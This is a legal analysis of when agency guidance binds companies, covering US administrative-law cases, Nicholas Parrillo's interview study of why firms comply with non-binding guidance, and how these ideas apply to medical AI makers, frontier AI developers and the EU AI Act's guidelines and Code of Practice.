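An agency can also reverse an interpretation without notice and comment. In 2006 the Department of Labor said typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it said they were. The D.C. Circuit had required notice and comment when an agency significantly changed its settled reading of a regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), because the APA does not require notice and comment for interpretive rules, whether new or revised. The Court added that this convenience has a drawback for agencies, since interpretive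 rules lack the force of law.

So an interpretation that favours a company may not last. Congress sometimes limits this risk with a safe harbour, a provision that protects people from liability if they follow a named document. The overtime law has one for employers who relied in good faith on the department's written interpretations.

### Catching a binding rule presented as guidance

Courts often look first at wording. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to set "action levels" for contaminants in food, including a limit of 20 parts per billion in corn for aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. The FDA maintained that these levels did not bind courts, food producers or the agency itself. The D.C. Circuit held in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) that they were legislative rules. The FDA's own regulations described an action level as defining when food was adulterated,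 which is mandatory language. Producers also had to ask for exceptions, which would have been unnecessary if the levels did not bind them. Consumer advocates brought the case, so the notice-and-comment requirement protects more than industry.

The judges added that agencies may still write guidelines for their staff without a court turning them into binding rules. A guideline's status depends on whether officials remain free to depart from it.

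An agency can treat a guidance document as settling every case even when its wording is mild. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance on how often factories and power plants should measure their emissions. Power companies and trade associations for the chemical and petroleum industries challenged it before the D.C. Circuit in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (Randolph, 2000). The EPA pointed to a closing paragraph saying the document was intended "solely as guidance". According to the law firm Honigman, the court dismissed this as boilerplate that the EPA had put in all its guidance since 1991.

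The court looked instead at how the EPA used the document and found that the agency was treating it as if it were a final rule (Edwards, 2000). Under the court's test, guidance is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or state officials to believe that the agency will declare permits invalid unless they comply. The court set aside the whole document.

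Even a press release can count as a binding regulation. In 2001, the EPA announced in one that it would not consider studies in which outside parties had tested pesticides on people. The D.C. Circuit (2003) held that the announcement was a binding regulation issued without notice and comment, and restored the earlier practice of judging such studies case by case.

Courts also ask whether a document has its own legal effect, meaning that it adds a duty not found in existing law. In *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993), mine operators already had to report diagnosed lung disease, and the agency told them that a chest X-ray above a certain score counted as a diagnosis. The D.C. Circuit treated this as interpretation of the existing rule, because the agency could already enforce the reporting regulation. The court would probably have ruled differently if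 the agency had needed the new text to bring a case, or if the text had effectively amended an earlier regulation.

Precise numbers are particularly hard to defend as interpretation. *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) concerned a dealer in lions and tigers whose perimeter fence was six feet high. The regulation required enclosures strong enough for the animals, but an internal memo demanded eight feet. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the department could not derive eight feet from the regulation by interpreting it, so the requirement needed notice and comment. An agency that enforced "reasonable security" through an exact pass mark on a hacking test would face the same objection. Saying that reasonable security normally includes such a test would be safer but less useful to an auditor.

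These tests do not always give the same answer. *Judicial Review of Agency Guidance* (2014) distinguishes several lines of cases within the D.C. Circuit alone. Another appeals court described the boundary as "enshrouded in considerable smog", and the court in a later case on FDA import alerts agreed with that description (Syfert reproduces the ruling).

In *Community Nutrition Institute, Laura A. Rogers v. Frank Young*, Starr dissented in part because he preferred the simpler test of the 1974 case, which depends on a document's practical effect in later proceedings. Under that test, the FDA's action levels did not bind anyone if the agency still had to prove in court that the corn was adulterated. But the test could miss much of the problem in *Appalachian Power*, where a plant needed a permit long before anyone had to prove a violation.

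A company may not be able to get a court to review agency guidance. Courts generally review only final agency action, which has to determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. An agency can therefore argue that nobody can challenge its guidance because it binds nobody. The EPA made this argument in *Appalachian Power* and lost. When the argument succeeds, a company may have to wait to challenge the guidance until the agency brings a case against it.

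### How much weight an agency's reading carries

Guidance that creates no duty can still influence how a court reads an existing one. The oldest doctrine comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which employees at a Texas meatpacking plant claimed overtime for nights spent on site in case of fire. The official in charge of the overtime law had published a bulletin on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court said his view did not bind judges, but they could properly use it as guidance. Its weight would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how good his reasoning was, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

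Agencies can get stronger deference, which means that a court accepts their reading in place of its own, when they interpret their own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a dispute over a Vietnam veteran's disability benefits, the Supreme Court kept this doctrine but restricted it. A court should defer only if:

1. the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried all the usual tools of interpretation;
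2. the agency's reading is reasonable;
3. the reading is the agency's official position, not one employee's opinion;
4. the question draws on the agency's expertise;
5. the reading reflects fair and considered judgement, so it is not an argument invented for the lawsuit or an unfair surprise to the people it affects.

Justice Scalia argued in *Perez* that deference lets agencies make binding law without notice and comment, since an interpretive rule has the force of law if judges must accept it. Four justices answered in *Kisor* that an agency cannot base an enforcement action on an interpretive rule alone, and that courts still decide whether to defer. Their answer is good on enforcement but only partly meets Scalia's objection, because an agency's guidance may still be the reason a company loses a case over an ambiguous regulation.

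The biggest recent change came in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984). Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

| Doctrine | What it covers | What the court does | Effect of *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* | Ambiguous statutes | Accepts any reasonable reading by the agency | Ended |
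| *Kisor* | An agency's own ambiguous regulations | Accepts the agency's reading if it meets the five conditions | Not overruled |
| *Skidmore* | Agency readings generally | Gives the reading as much weight as its quality deserves | Left standing |
| Delegated discretion | Statutes that leave a choice to the agency | Checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly | Left standing |

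*Loper Bright* changed less for guidance than for regulations. The Supreme Court had already decided in 2000 and 2001 that opinion letters and similar informal documents usually qualified only for *Skidmore* weight. Regulations issued through notice and comment had a much better chance of *Chevron* deference, but they have lost that advantage in disputes over what a statute means. Unlike guidance, however, a valid legislative rule is still binding.

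In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the governing statute for itself and struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. Under *Chevron*, another court had largely accepted both the commission's earlier decision to adopt such rules and its later decision to repeal them.

A favourable interpretation from an agency also protects companies less than it used to. The Federal Communications Commission had decided that a law against unsolicited advertising faxes did not cover faxes received through online services, and the lower courts treated that decision as binding in a private lawsuit. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that the trial judge had to interpret the law independently, giving the commission's view appropriate respect. If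 a customer sues an AI developer that followed an agency's lenient interpretation, the judge could likewise adopt a stricter one.

Judges still defer when Congress has left a decision to an agency. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much to cover in an environmental review. If Congress authorised an agency to decide which tests were appropriate for AI models, the agency could still choose them under *Loper Bright*.

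### Presidents' rules on guidance

Courts review guidance one document at a time, often years after an agency issued it. Presidents have tried to control guidance across the government, but their policies have not lasted once the other party took the presidency.

The first Trump administration began restricting agency guidance at the Department of Justice. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Guidance* describes a 2017 memo by Attorney General Jeff Sessions against "binding" guidance and a 2018 memo by Associate Attorney General Rachel Brand that limited how guidance could be used to prove violations in civil enforcement cases. In October 2019, Executive Order 13891 extended the policy to other agencies, requiring them to put their guidance on searchable websites and adopt regulations on how they issued it. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* counts 32 departments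 and agencies that adopted such regulations.

President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2021 and told agencies to rescind the regulations. The FDA's rule on good guidance survived because Congress had put its main requirements into a statute in 1997. Under that statute, guidance does not bind the FDA, but the agency must ensure that employees depart from it only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. FDA guidance therefore constrains the agency's own staff more than it constrains companies.

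The institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, argues that the 2021 revocation freed agencies to impose duties through guidance instead of formal rules. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) supports this with a count of federal guidance materials, which rose from more than 73,000 in autumn 2020 to almost 110,000 in summer 2022. The revocation is unlikely to explain all of that growth. Agencies also issued a great deal of guidance in that period because of the COVID-19 pandemic, as the institute acknowledges, and the count does not show how many of the documents were meant to bind anyone.

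President Trump revoked Biden's order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). That removed the instruction to abandon the 2019 policy but did not restate the policy's requirements. Departments have since made their own changes.

In January 2025 the Department of Justice finished removing its earlier limits on guidance from the federal regulations, after a consultation that drew two comments, both in favour. It reversed itself on 5 February, when the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, issued *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025). This document calls guidance unlawful if it was issued without the required rulemaking but purports to directly affect private parties' rights and obligations. *DOJ’s Shifting View of Guidance Documents* (Burba and Mathur, 2025) says that Bondi's document revived the substance of the Sessions and Brand memos,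 although Foley & Lardner's *Renewed Prohibition on Use of Sub-Regulatory Guidance* describes the revival as tacit.

The Department of Justice still listed Bondi's memo on a web page updated in August 2026. But the memo is itself guidance and, according to a footnote, creates no right enforceable in court. A company could quote it when negotiating with the department's lawyers, but could not ask a judge to dismiss a case because those lawyers had ignored it.

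The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) is much firmer. It took effect on 27 May 2026, restores procedures the department repealed in 2021, and covers the agency that regulates vehicle safety. Lawyers must review all guidance before release, and staff must make a good-faith estimate of its cost. Guidance that recommends conduct beyond what the law requires must state prominently that it lacks the force of law and does not bind the public. The rule also gives companies an express right to enforce its protections in the department's own proceedings. Because it is a published regulation, a later administration would have to repeal it formally, as the Biden administration did with the earlier version.

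An administration with a policy against improper guidance can still issue it. In August 2025 a federal judge in Maryland struck down a letter in which the Department of Education had threatened schools' funding over diversity programmes, partly because the department had issued it without notice and comment. Officials can also speak of guidance as if it had been binding, when strictly only the laws behind it were enforceable. Walsh (2026) reports in *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean* that the Education and Justice departments declared seven civil rights documents "no longer enforceable" in November 2026.

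### The tests applied to two AI documents

A 2020 statute directed NIST to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, which *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes as voluntary. Its advice falls under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so it has no cases to decide under the framework. The framework also does not interpret a statute, so a court has no agency interpretation to weigh under *Skidmore*. Any weight it gains in a negligence case would come from careful developers' practices rather than NIST's authority.

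NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. This process resembles notice and comment, but consultation cannot make a text binding unless Congress has also given the agency power to bind.

The 2023 version of NIST's framework is still current, although the institute's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says a revision is under way. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House can ask for such changes without notice and comment because the framework imposes no duties. The changes could have larger effects in states whose laws refer to the framework.

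*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is more specific. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, including shutting down undesired activity, checking containment before letting an agent resume work, and notifying the government. The document calls the practices voluntary but also says they "should be continuously consulted and implemented". Its disclaimer is more credible than the EPA's, which failed because the agency was using its guidance to control permits. AI developers do not need a permit from any of the three agencies.

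The binding force of an AI document is harder to judge when the agency that issued it has enforcement powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and it can fine them or order them to stop unsafe practices. OCC (2026) gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in activities such as lending, payments and fraud detection. Its subjects include human control, testing, cybersecurity, outside vendors and internal audit. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term that agencies have had to use since a presidential order of 29 September 2026. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

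The framework's wording suggests that it is guidance. It is written for examiners and describes its controls and risk tiers as "illustrative", which leaves banks room to use different ones. It also seems to have little legal effect of its own, because the OCC could already act against a bank whose use of AI was unsafe. To do so, the OCC would have to prove that the practice was unsafe, and showing that the bank lacked one of the framework's controls would not be enough.

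How examiners use the framework matters more. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans without human review, but checks a large sample of its decisions every day. An examiner who considers whether the sampling works is using the framework as guidance. If examiners across the country rejected every such system because the framework mentions human control, a bank could argue that headquarters had issued a binding rule, as the EPA did in *Appalachian Power*. Under a regulation the OCC adopted in 2021, its examiners are not to criticise a bank for "violating" supervisory guidance.

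If a dispute over the loan system reached court, the judge would decide independently what the banking statutes mean. The OCC's framework might carry some weight under *Skidmore*, because the agency has long experience of how banks fail. But the agency has had little time to show it applies the framework consistently. A judge would also want reasons for any particular control, and the framework, as a list written for examiners, may not give them.

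## Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

A bank that disagreed with an examiner over the OCC's AI framework could point out that guidance does not bind it. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) reports that a former senior Federal Reserve official who has advised banks thinks a bank should not say this to an examiner. Courts have tests for identifying guidance that an agency uses as a binding rule, but very few guidance documents reach a court. Firms mostly decide for themselves whether to comply, and they often comply even when they think they have a good legal argument for refusing.

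### The interviews

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, did the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agencies' procedures. Between September 2016 and July 2017 he interviewed 135 people about eight areas of regulation, including medicines, the environment, banking and workplace safety. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Of the interviewees, 48% worked in industry, 26% were career officials and 19% came from NGOs and unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 were former agency employees.

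He started with well-connected people he knew through the conference and asked them who had practical experience of guidance. He interviewed the people they named and asked them for more names, following these referrals furthest for the EPA and the FDA. He did not use fixed questions because too little was known about the subject for him to be sure what to ask.

This method is good for learning why firms behave as they do, but not how often they do so, as Edward Rubin notes in a review for Jotwell. He still finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience call a practice widespread. Referrals also tend to lead to prominent people in a field, so the study is probably less informative about small firms that rarely deal with a regulator.

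Many firms want guidance, so compliance is not always a sign of pressure. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018) quotes a drug company executive who would rather know what the FDA was thinking than "wait twenty years" for a formal rule. Pressure matters when a firm would prefer not to follow the guidance.

### Four sources of pressure

Firms can find guidance almost impossible to ignore when they need the agency's prior approval. The FDA must approve drugs and many medical devices before anyone can sell them. If a drug company asks to run its trials differently from the guidance, the agency will often reply that it can, "but it will be a review issue", meaning that the FDA will decide whether the trials were acceptable only after the company has paid for them. One former official said an applicant should be grateful to learn the agency's wishes "before I spent $100 million on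 it!"

The pressure to follow guidance is greater if the approval is valuable, the criteria are unclear, a second application would be expensive or the agency can delay its decision. The prospect of delay can be enough to make a firm comply. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until an EPA office certifies its emissions, so they do what that office asks. A paper mill renewing its air permit can keep running under the old one while it waits, so it can argue harder. The pressure may also disappear once the firm has its approval. A pesticide maker will do almost anything the EPA wants before registration, but afterwards, according to an EPA official, it can refuse requests by saying "thanks, we're not interested".

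Continuous monitoring gives firms a different reason to comply, and banks are Parrillo's main example. Several agencies may examine the same bank, each every one to three years. The rules are so complicated that no bank follows all of them all the time, and banks want examiners to treat their lapses as honest mistakes. Following guidance helps them earn the examiners' trust. In one case an examiner criticised a bank by citing an article he had written himself for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank gave in because "we don't want to fight with our examiner". Another interviewee thought a bank would give up $10 million or $20 million of business to avoid antagonising its regulator, but perhaps not $100 million.

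The OCC's regulation against examiners criticising banks for "violating" guidance therefore has limited effect, because a bank may still follow the guidance to keep the examiner's goodwill on other matters. Several people told Parrillo that firms exaggerate the risk of retaliation, at least at the FDA, but a firm that believes in the risk will still act on it.

Compliance officers add pressure from inside the firm to follow guidance. Federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged companies to build compliance departments since 1991, and prosecutors have required them in settlements. Compliance staff have professional and career reasons to stay on good terms with the agency, and many are not lawyers. A healthcare lawyer who lectured to a group of compliance officers said they were taken aback by the idea that a company might question whether the agency that runs Medicare, the public health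 insurance scheme for older people, had followed the right procedure in adopting a policy. Parrillo is more cautious about this source of pressure than about the other three, because compliance officers' influence varies between companies and there is little public data on it.

The last source is the expected cost of enforcement. Parrillo lists four components, which combine roughly as D × (C + V × S). D is the chance that the agency detects the departure and brings a case, C is the cost of the case whatever its outcome, V is the chance that the agency finds a violation, and S is the cost of the sanction. C includes bad publicity, which hurts some firms much more than others. Studies of share prices found that when a company was accused of harming its customers or investors, its market value often fell by much more than the penalties it later paid. When the alleged harm was to outsiders,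 as with most pollution, the fall roughly matched the penalties.

If S is large enough, a firm may comply even when the other numbers are small. The inspector general of the US health department can exclude hospitals and doctors from Medicare and other federal programmes, and excluded 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year around the time of the study. Some excluded hospitals closed soon afterwards. Even a hospital with a good argument that the agency's guidance misreads the law can hardly risk closure to test it, so it follows the guidance or settles.

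Only four interviewees mentioned courts' deference to agencies as a reason to follow guidance, so the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* has probably changed firms' everyday behaviour less than its importance to lawyers suggests.

### Where firms take their chances

If these four pressures explain compliance, firms should follow guidance less when the pressures are weak. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, does not approve anything in advance. It had only enough inspectors to visit each employer about once a century, and its fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. A former OSHA official said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Large companies with their own safety staff were more likely to follow it, although some knew more about safety than OSHA did and found its guidance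 frustrating.

The Federal Trade Commission had similar trouble in consumer protection. David Vladeck, who used to run that work, said guidance could not raise an industry's standards because the commission still had to prove in each case that a firm had broken the law. It sued about 25 fraudulent debt-settlement businesses while many others carried on. Only a binding rule "turned the tide", by making cases quick to bring.

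The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined all the large banks under its authority, and the banks also needed regulators' permission for mergers and new branches. Many of the other lenders and debt collectors it oversaw were not regularly examined and did not need such permission. A former senior official said that banks read the bureau's guidance and usually acted on it, while the other firms were more "willing to take their chances". The guidance had the same legal status for both groups, so the difference is hard to explain by legal status. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of examinations, because banks differ from debt collectors in other ways too.

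### Why agencies refuse exceptions

A firm can ask an agency to let it depart from guidance, and the agency is supposed to consider the request with an open mind, but officials often refuse even when they would like to be flexible.

One reason firms follow guidance is that agencies are reluctant to make exceptions to it. An exception for one company puts its rivals at a disadvantage, and they may stop cooperating with an agency they no longer trust. Members of Congress and journalists may also suspect favouritism. Coleen Klasmeier, a lawyer who represents companies before the FDA, said it was "far more common" for companies to complain that a reviewer had strayed from guidance than that one had followed it too closely. A former EPA official said his colleagues sometimes told a company that it was right but that they could not help.

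Officials also worry that if they grant one firm an exception, others will hear of it and ask for the same treatment. According to a former Medicare official, staff there thought that refusing everyone was fair and saved them from meetings full of "hard luck stories".

Some of the obstacles to departing from guidance are inside the agency. Checking an alternative may require new research, and a busy senior official usually has to approve it. Managers do not like to overrule staff they depend on, and firms are afraid to appeal to an official's superior when that official will handle their next application. Many officials are scientists or inspectors who do not find the difference between a rule and guidance intuitive. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said she and others were "always having to correct" staff about it.

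Parrillo's remedy is "principled flexibility". When the agency grants an exception, it gives its reasons in writing, makes them public and applies them to similar cases from then on.

Suppose that guidance recommends testing a diagnostic device at three hospitals. The maker of a device for a very rare disease shows that only one hospital treats enough patients, and offers to follow those patients for longer instead. The agency agrees and publishes its reasons. Another company working on an equally rare disease can now rely on that decision to get the same treatment, but a company working on diabetes cannot, because the agency's reasons apply only when patients are scarce.

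This approach to exceptions is expensive. Agency staff have to investigate the company's account rather than simply accept it, then explain their decision in writing without revealing trade secrets. The Federal Aviation Administration protects those secrets by negotiating over new technology in private and publishing a general policy once the technology is more mature. Companies may also hesitate to pay for the evidence behind an exception that their competitors can then use for free.

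Agencies with heavy caseloads have little capacity to be flexible in applying guidance. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether the Clean Water Act covers a piece of land, and its field staff worked from a checklist. Parrillo therefore advises agencies to focus their flexibility on guidance that firms feel the most pressure to follow and that has the weakest case for consistency.

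### Do agencies use guidance to avoid making rules?

Many critics, including Robert Anthony in an influential 1992 article, have argued that agencies often intend their guidance to bind the public. On Anthony's account, agencies reserve some discretion on paper so that courts will not strike the guidance down, then apply it as strictly as a regulation. They get most of the benefits of a binding rule without having to consult anyone.

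Parrillo agrees that guidance is often coercive in practice but disputes that officials usually intend it to be. A drug company will follow FDA guidance, whatever the officials who wrote it intended, because it needs the agency's approval, which Congress requires. Senior officials presumably know this, but if knowing it were enough to make guidance improper, many agencies could hardly issue any.

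Parrillo's interviews also partly support Anthony. After the FDA made a rule on drug labels in 2006, it quickly issued about twenty guidance documents, and Klasmeier said many people saw them as an "end run" around the rule the White House had approved. A former general counsel of another agency recalled career staff trying to commit their superiors to policies by getting them to sign guidance. Parrillo is most troubled when officials refuse exceptions simply because they are sure the guidance is right. He thinks an agency that wants to close a policy to argument should put it through formal rulemaking.

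Officials are unlikely to admit to evading the law, so their accounts are weak evidence of good faith. But nearly three-quarters of the interviewees worked outside the agencies, and many of those from industry also attributed refusals to workload, fairness or fear of criticism, even though they had reason to complain. This makes Parrillo's explanation more convincing for most refusals.

It is less convincing as an explanation of why agencies choose guidance. An official can prefer guidance in good faith because it is quicker and changes behaviour almost as much. Parrillo, in *Challenges Agencies Face in Communicating by Guidance*, accepts that practical pressure gives agencies an opportunity to change firms' conduct while avoiding public comment and court review. Whether anyone planned this matters little to a firm that never had a chance to object. The motive matters more for reform, because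 better-behaved officials would not make a company less dependent on their approval.

### Medical AI and frontier models

Parrillo did not study AI developers, so applying his four factors to them is an inference. Nobody appears to have tested it with similar interviews.

A company whose software looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and will want to improve the software later. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is guidance on how to describe planned changes in advance. A company with such a plan can update its AI without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The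 company could therefore write its plan differently, but it would risk a slower review or a refusal.

Even draft guidance may influence what firms do. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft on what to include in applications, is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". Yet a trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval follow FDA drafts almost without exception.

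By contrast, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) needs no US licence to release a model, and the federal review of unreleased models is voluntary. The table shows how strong each pressure is likely to be.

| Source of pressure | Maker of an AI medical device | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Strong: no sales without the FDA's permission | Absent for the release of a model |
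| Continuous monitoring | Strong: repeated applications, and inspections after approval | Weak: contact with federal agencies is mostly voluntary |
| Compliance staff | Strong: specialists whose main job is dealing with the FDA | Moderate and probably growing as states pass laws, but with no single agency to please |
| Cost of enforcement | High: an FDA warning can lead to lawsuits and lost customers | Uncertain: there are few developers to watch, but much of their conduct is internal |

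On this reasoning, the device maker will usually follow FDA guidance even where it disagrees. The frontier developer will follow the incident-response practices from NIST and the two security agencies mainly where they suit it or match what it already does. Like the large employers that knew more than OSHA, it may have the expertise to follow the advice but also the confidence to reject it. Publicity may not make up for the missing pressures. If the share-price studies apply to AI, a developer would lose more by harming its customers than by harming other people, but the worst risks from frontier models are largely to people who aren't its customers.

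Frontier developers could come under more pressure to follow the guidance even if its legal status did not change. Parrillo counts government money as a form of prior approval, so developers would have a strong reason to follow NIST's advice if federal buyers began asking about it. Regular contact with officials through the voluntary review could also create relationships that developers wanted to protect.

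Some medical software can also escape the pressure. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some tools that advise healthcare professionals from the definition of a medical device, provided that, among other conditions, they don't analyse medical images. Excluded tools don't need FDA clearance. The stroke software would not qualify because it analyses scans.

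Generative AI could lead some frontier developers to treat guidance more as medical device makers do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's early view that the risk of medical devices using generative AI generally rises as the software becomes more directive or autonomous. A frontier developer that sold its model as a diagnostic device would probably study FDA discussion papers as closely as other device makers do, but still treat federal advice on its general-purpose models as optional.

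## Codes, guidelines and standards under European and British law

Frontier developers need little from US federal agencies, but in the EU the European Commission can demand their documents, fine them and order a model off the market. The AI Act gives the Commission these powers but describes developers' duties only briefly. Most of the detail is in guidelines and a code of practice, and technical standards may follow, but none of these binds a company by itself.

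### One duty at five levels

Article 55 of the Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely, for example by endangering public health or security. Providers must evaluate their models, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattack, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The last duty is the broadest, and the article does not specify how often a provider must assess the risks or how far it must reduce them. The table shows how other texts add detail to this duty.

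| Text | Who writes it? | Whom does it bind? | What may a court do with it? | What does a company gain by following it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | The EU's legislators | Every provider of such a model | Apply it, and annul a Commission decision that misreads it | It meets its legal duty |
| Recitals | The same legislators | Nobody, on their own | Use them to interpret the article, but not to override it | An argument about what the article means |
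| Commission guidelines | The Commission | No company, but to some extent the Commission | Consider them and still prefer another reading | A good idea of when the Commission will act |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Nobody at law; signatories undertake to follow it | Treat compliance with it as evidence | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard (none yet) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody | Interpret it as part of EU law | A presumption that it meets the duty, as far as the standard covers it |

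Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They have no binding force by themselves, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but regulators and judges use them to interpret the articles. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from what an article provides.

A recital can still settle what an article means. Article 55 refers to "an approved code of practice". The original Act let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have made that code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, removed this power but left the word "approved" in Article 55. Read literally, the article now refers to a status that no code can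 obtain. Recital 41 of the Omnibus resolves this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54 where it evidently means Article 55, but a court would probably overlook the slip, because otherwise part of the Act would have no effect.

Recital 117 of the original Act is harder to reconcile with Article 55. As reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, the recital makes the presumption for harmonised standards depend on an assessment by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 contains no such condition. If the AI Office never made the assessment, a provider that followed a published standard could argue that the presumption still applied, and *Nilsson* would support that argument.

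### Guidelines from the Commission

The Commission published guidelines for providers of general-purpose models in July 2025. They mainly help companies work out whether the duties apply to them. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's summary, says the guidelines are "not legally binding" but show how the Commission will enforce the Act.

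For example, the guidelines suggest that a company that further trains another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if the training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Act does not set this threshold, so a court could choose a different test. An American court might object to such an exact number in an interpretive rule, as one did to the eight-foot fence requirement for lions and tigers. EU law has no general equivalent of notice and comment, though the Commission consulted the public before issuing the guidelines.

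A company that stays below the threshold has some protection, because guidelines can restrict the authority that wrote them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not simply ignore its published guidelines on fines, because doing so could breach general principles of EU law such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations. The Commission could still change the guidelines for the future.

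### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, and the experts produced three drafts before the final version of July 2025. The experts did not need AI companies' agreement on its contents, but the companies still had considerable influence, because the code would have been of little use if no major developer signed it.

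The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is about systemic risk. It requires signatories to write a safety framework and, under Commitment 8, to decide who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities:

- Risk oversight, which means supervising how the company manages systemic risk.
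- Risk ownership, which means managing the risks from particular models.
- Support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and checking on their work.
- Risk assurance, which means giving the company's leaders an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate.

Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check much of this by asking for names and budgets, but could check almost nothing against the words "assess and mitigate" in Article 55.

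By its own terms, the Code has no legal force. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Code's statement that it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Lawyers have nevertheless begun to interpret it like legislation. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It then offers a checklist for companies. The report is non-binding and the Code is voluntary, although the article that the Code explains is binding. A compliance officer may find the checklist very useful, but a judge would have little reason to treat a missed item as a breach of the Act.

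Signing the Code brings some practical benefits. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and that they will benefit from increased trust. It promised not to assume that signatories had broken their commitments just because they had not implemented every measure immediately after signing. Under the Act, the Commission must take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

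A company can withdraw its signature at any time, and a revised version of the Code applies to it only if it signs again. The Code is therefore similar to a voluntary pledge in how easily a company can leave. But a company that leaves still has the duty in Article 55 and must find another way to show that it complies, a requirement that does not arise from abandoning a White House pledge.

### Demonstrating compliance and presuming it

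Compliance with the Code is evidence that a provider has met its duty. Following a harmonised standard would instead create a presumption of conformity, meaning that the provider is taken to meet the matching legal duty unless the contrary is shown. Recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

The difference would matter most in a dispute. Suppose a provider runs every hacking test that the Code recommends and releases its model, and criminals then use the model to hack into hospitals' computer systems. The AI Office alleges that the provider failed to mitigate a systemic risk. The provider's test records would be good evidence in its favour, but the AI Office could weigh them against everything else it knew about the model. It might conclude that a careful provider would have noticed that the tests missed an obvious method of attack.

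If the provider had instead followed a harmonised standard on the same subject, it would be presumed to have complied. The AI Office would have to show that the provider had not followed the standard, that the standard did not cover this risk, or that the model failed to meet the duty despite the standard. Following a standard therefore gives the provider more protection than following the Code, but less than a true safe harbour of the kind found in some US laws, because the regulator can rebut the presumption.

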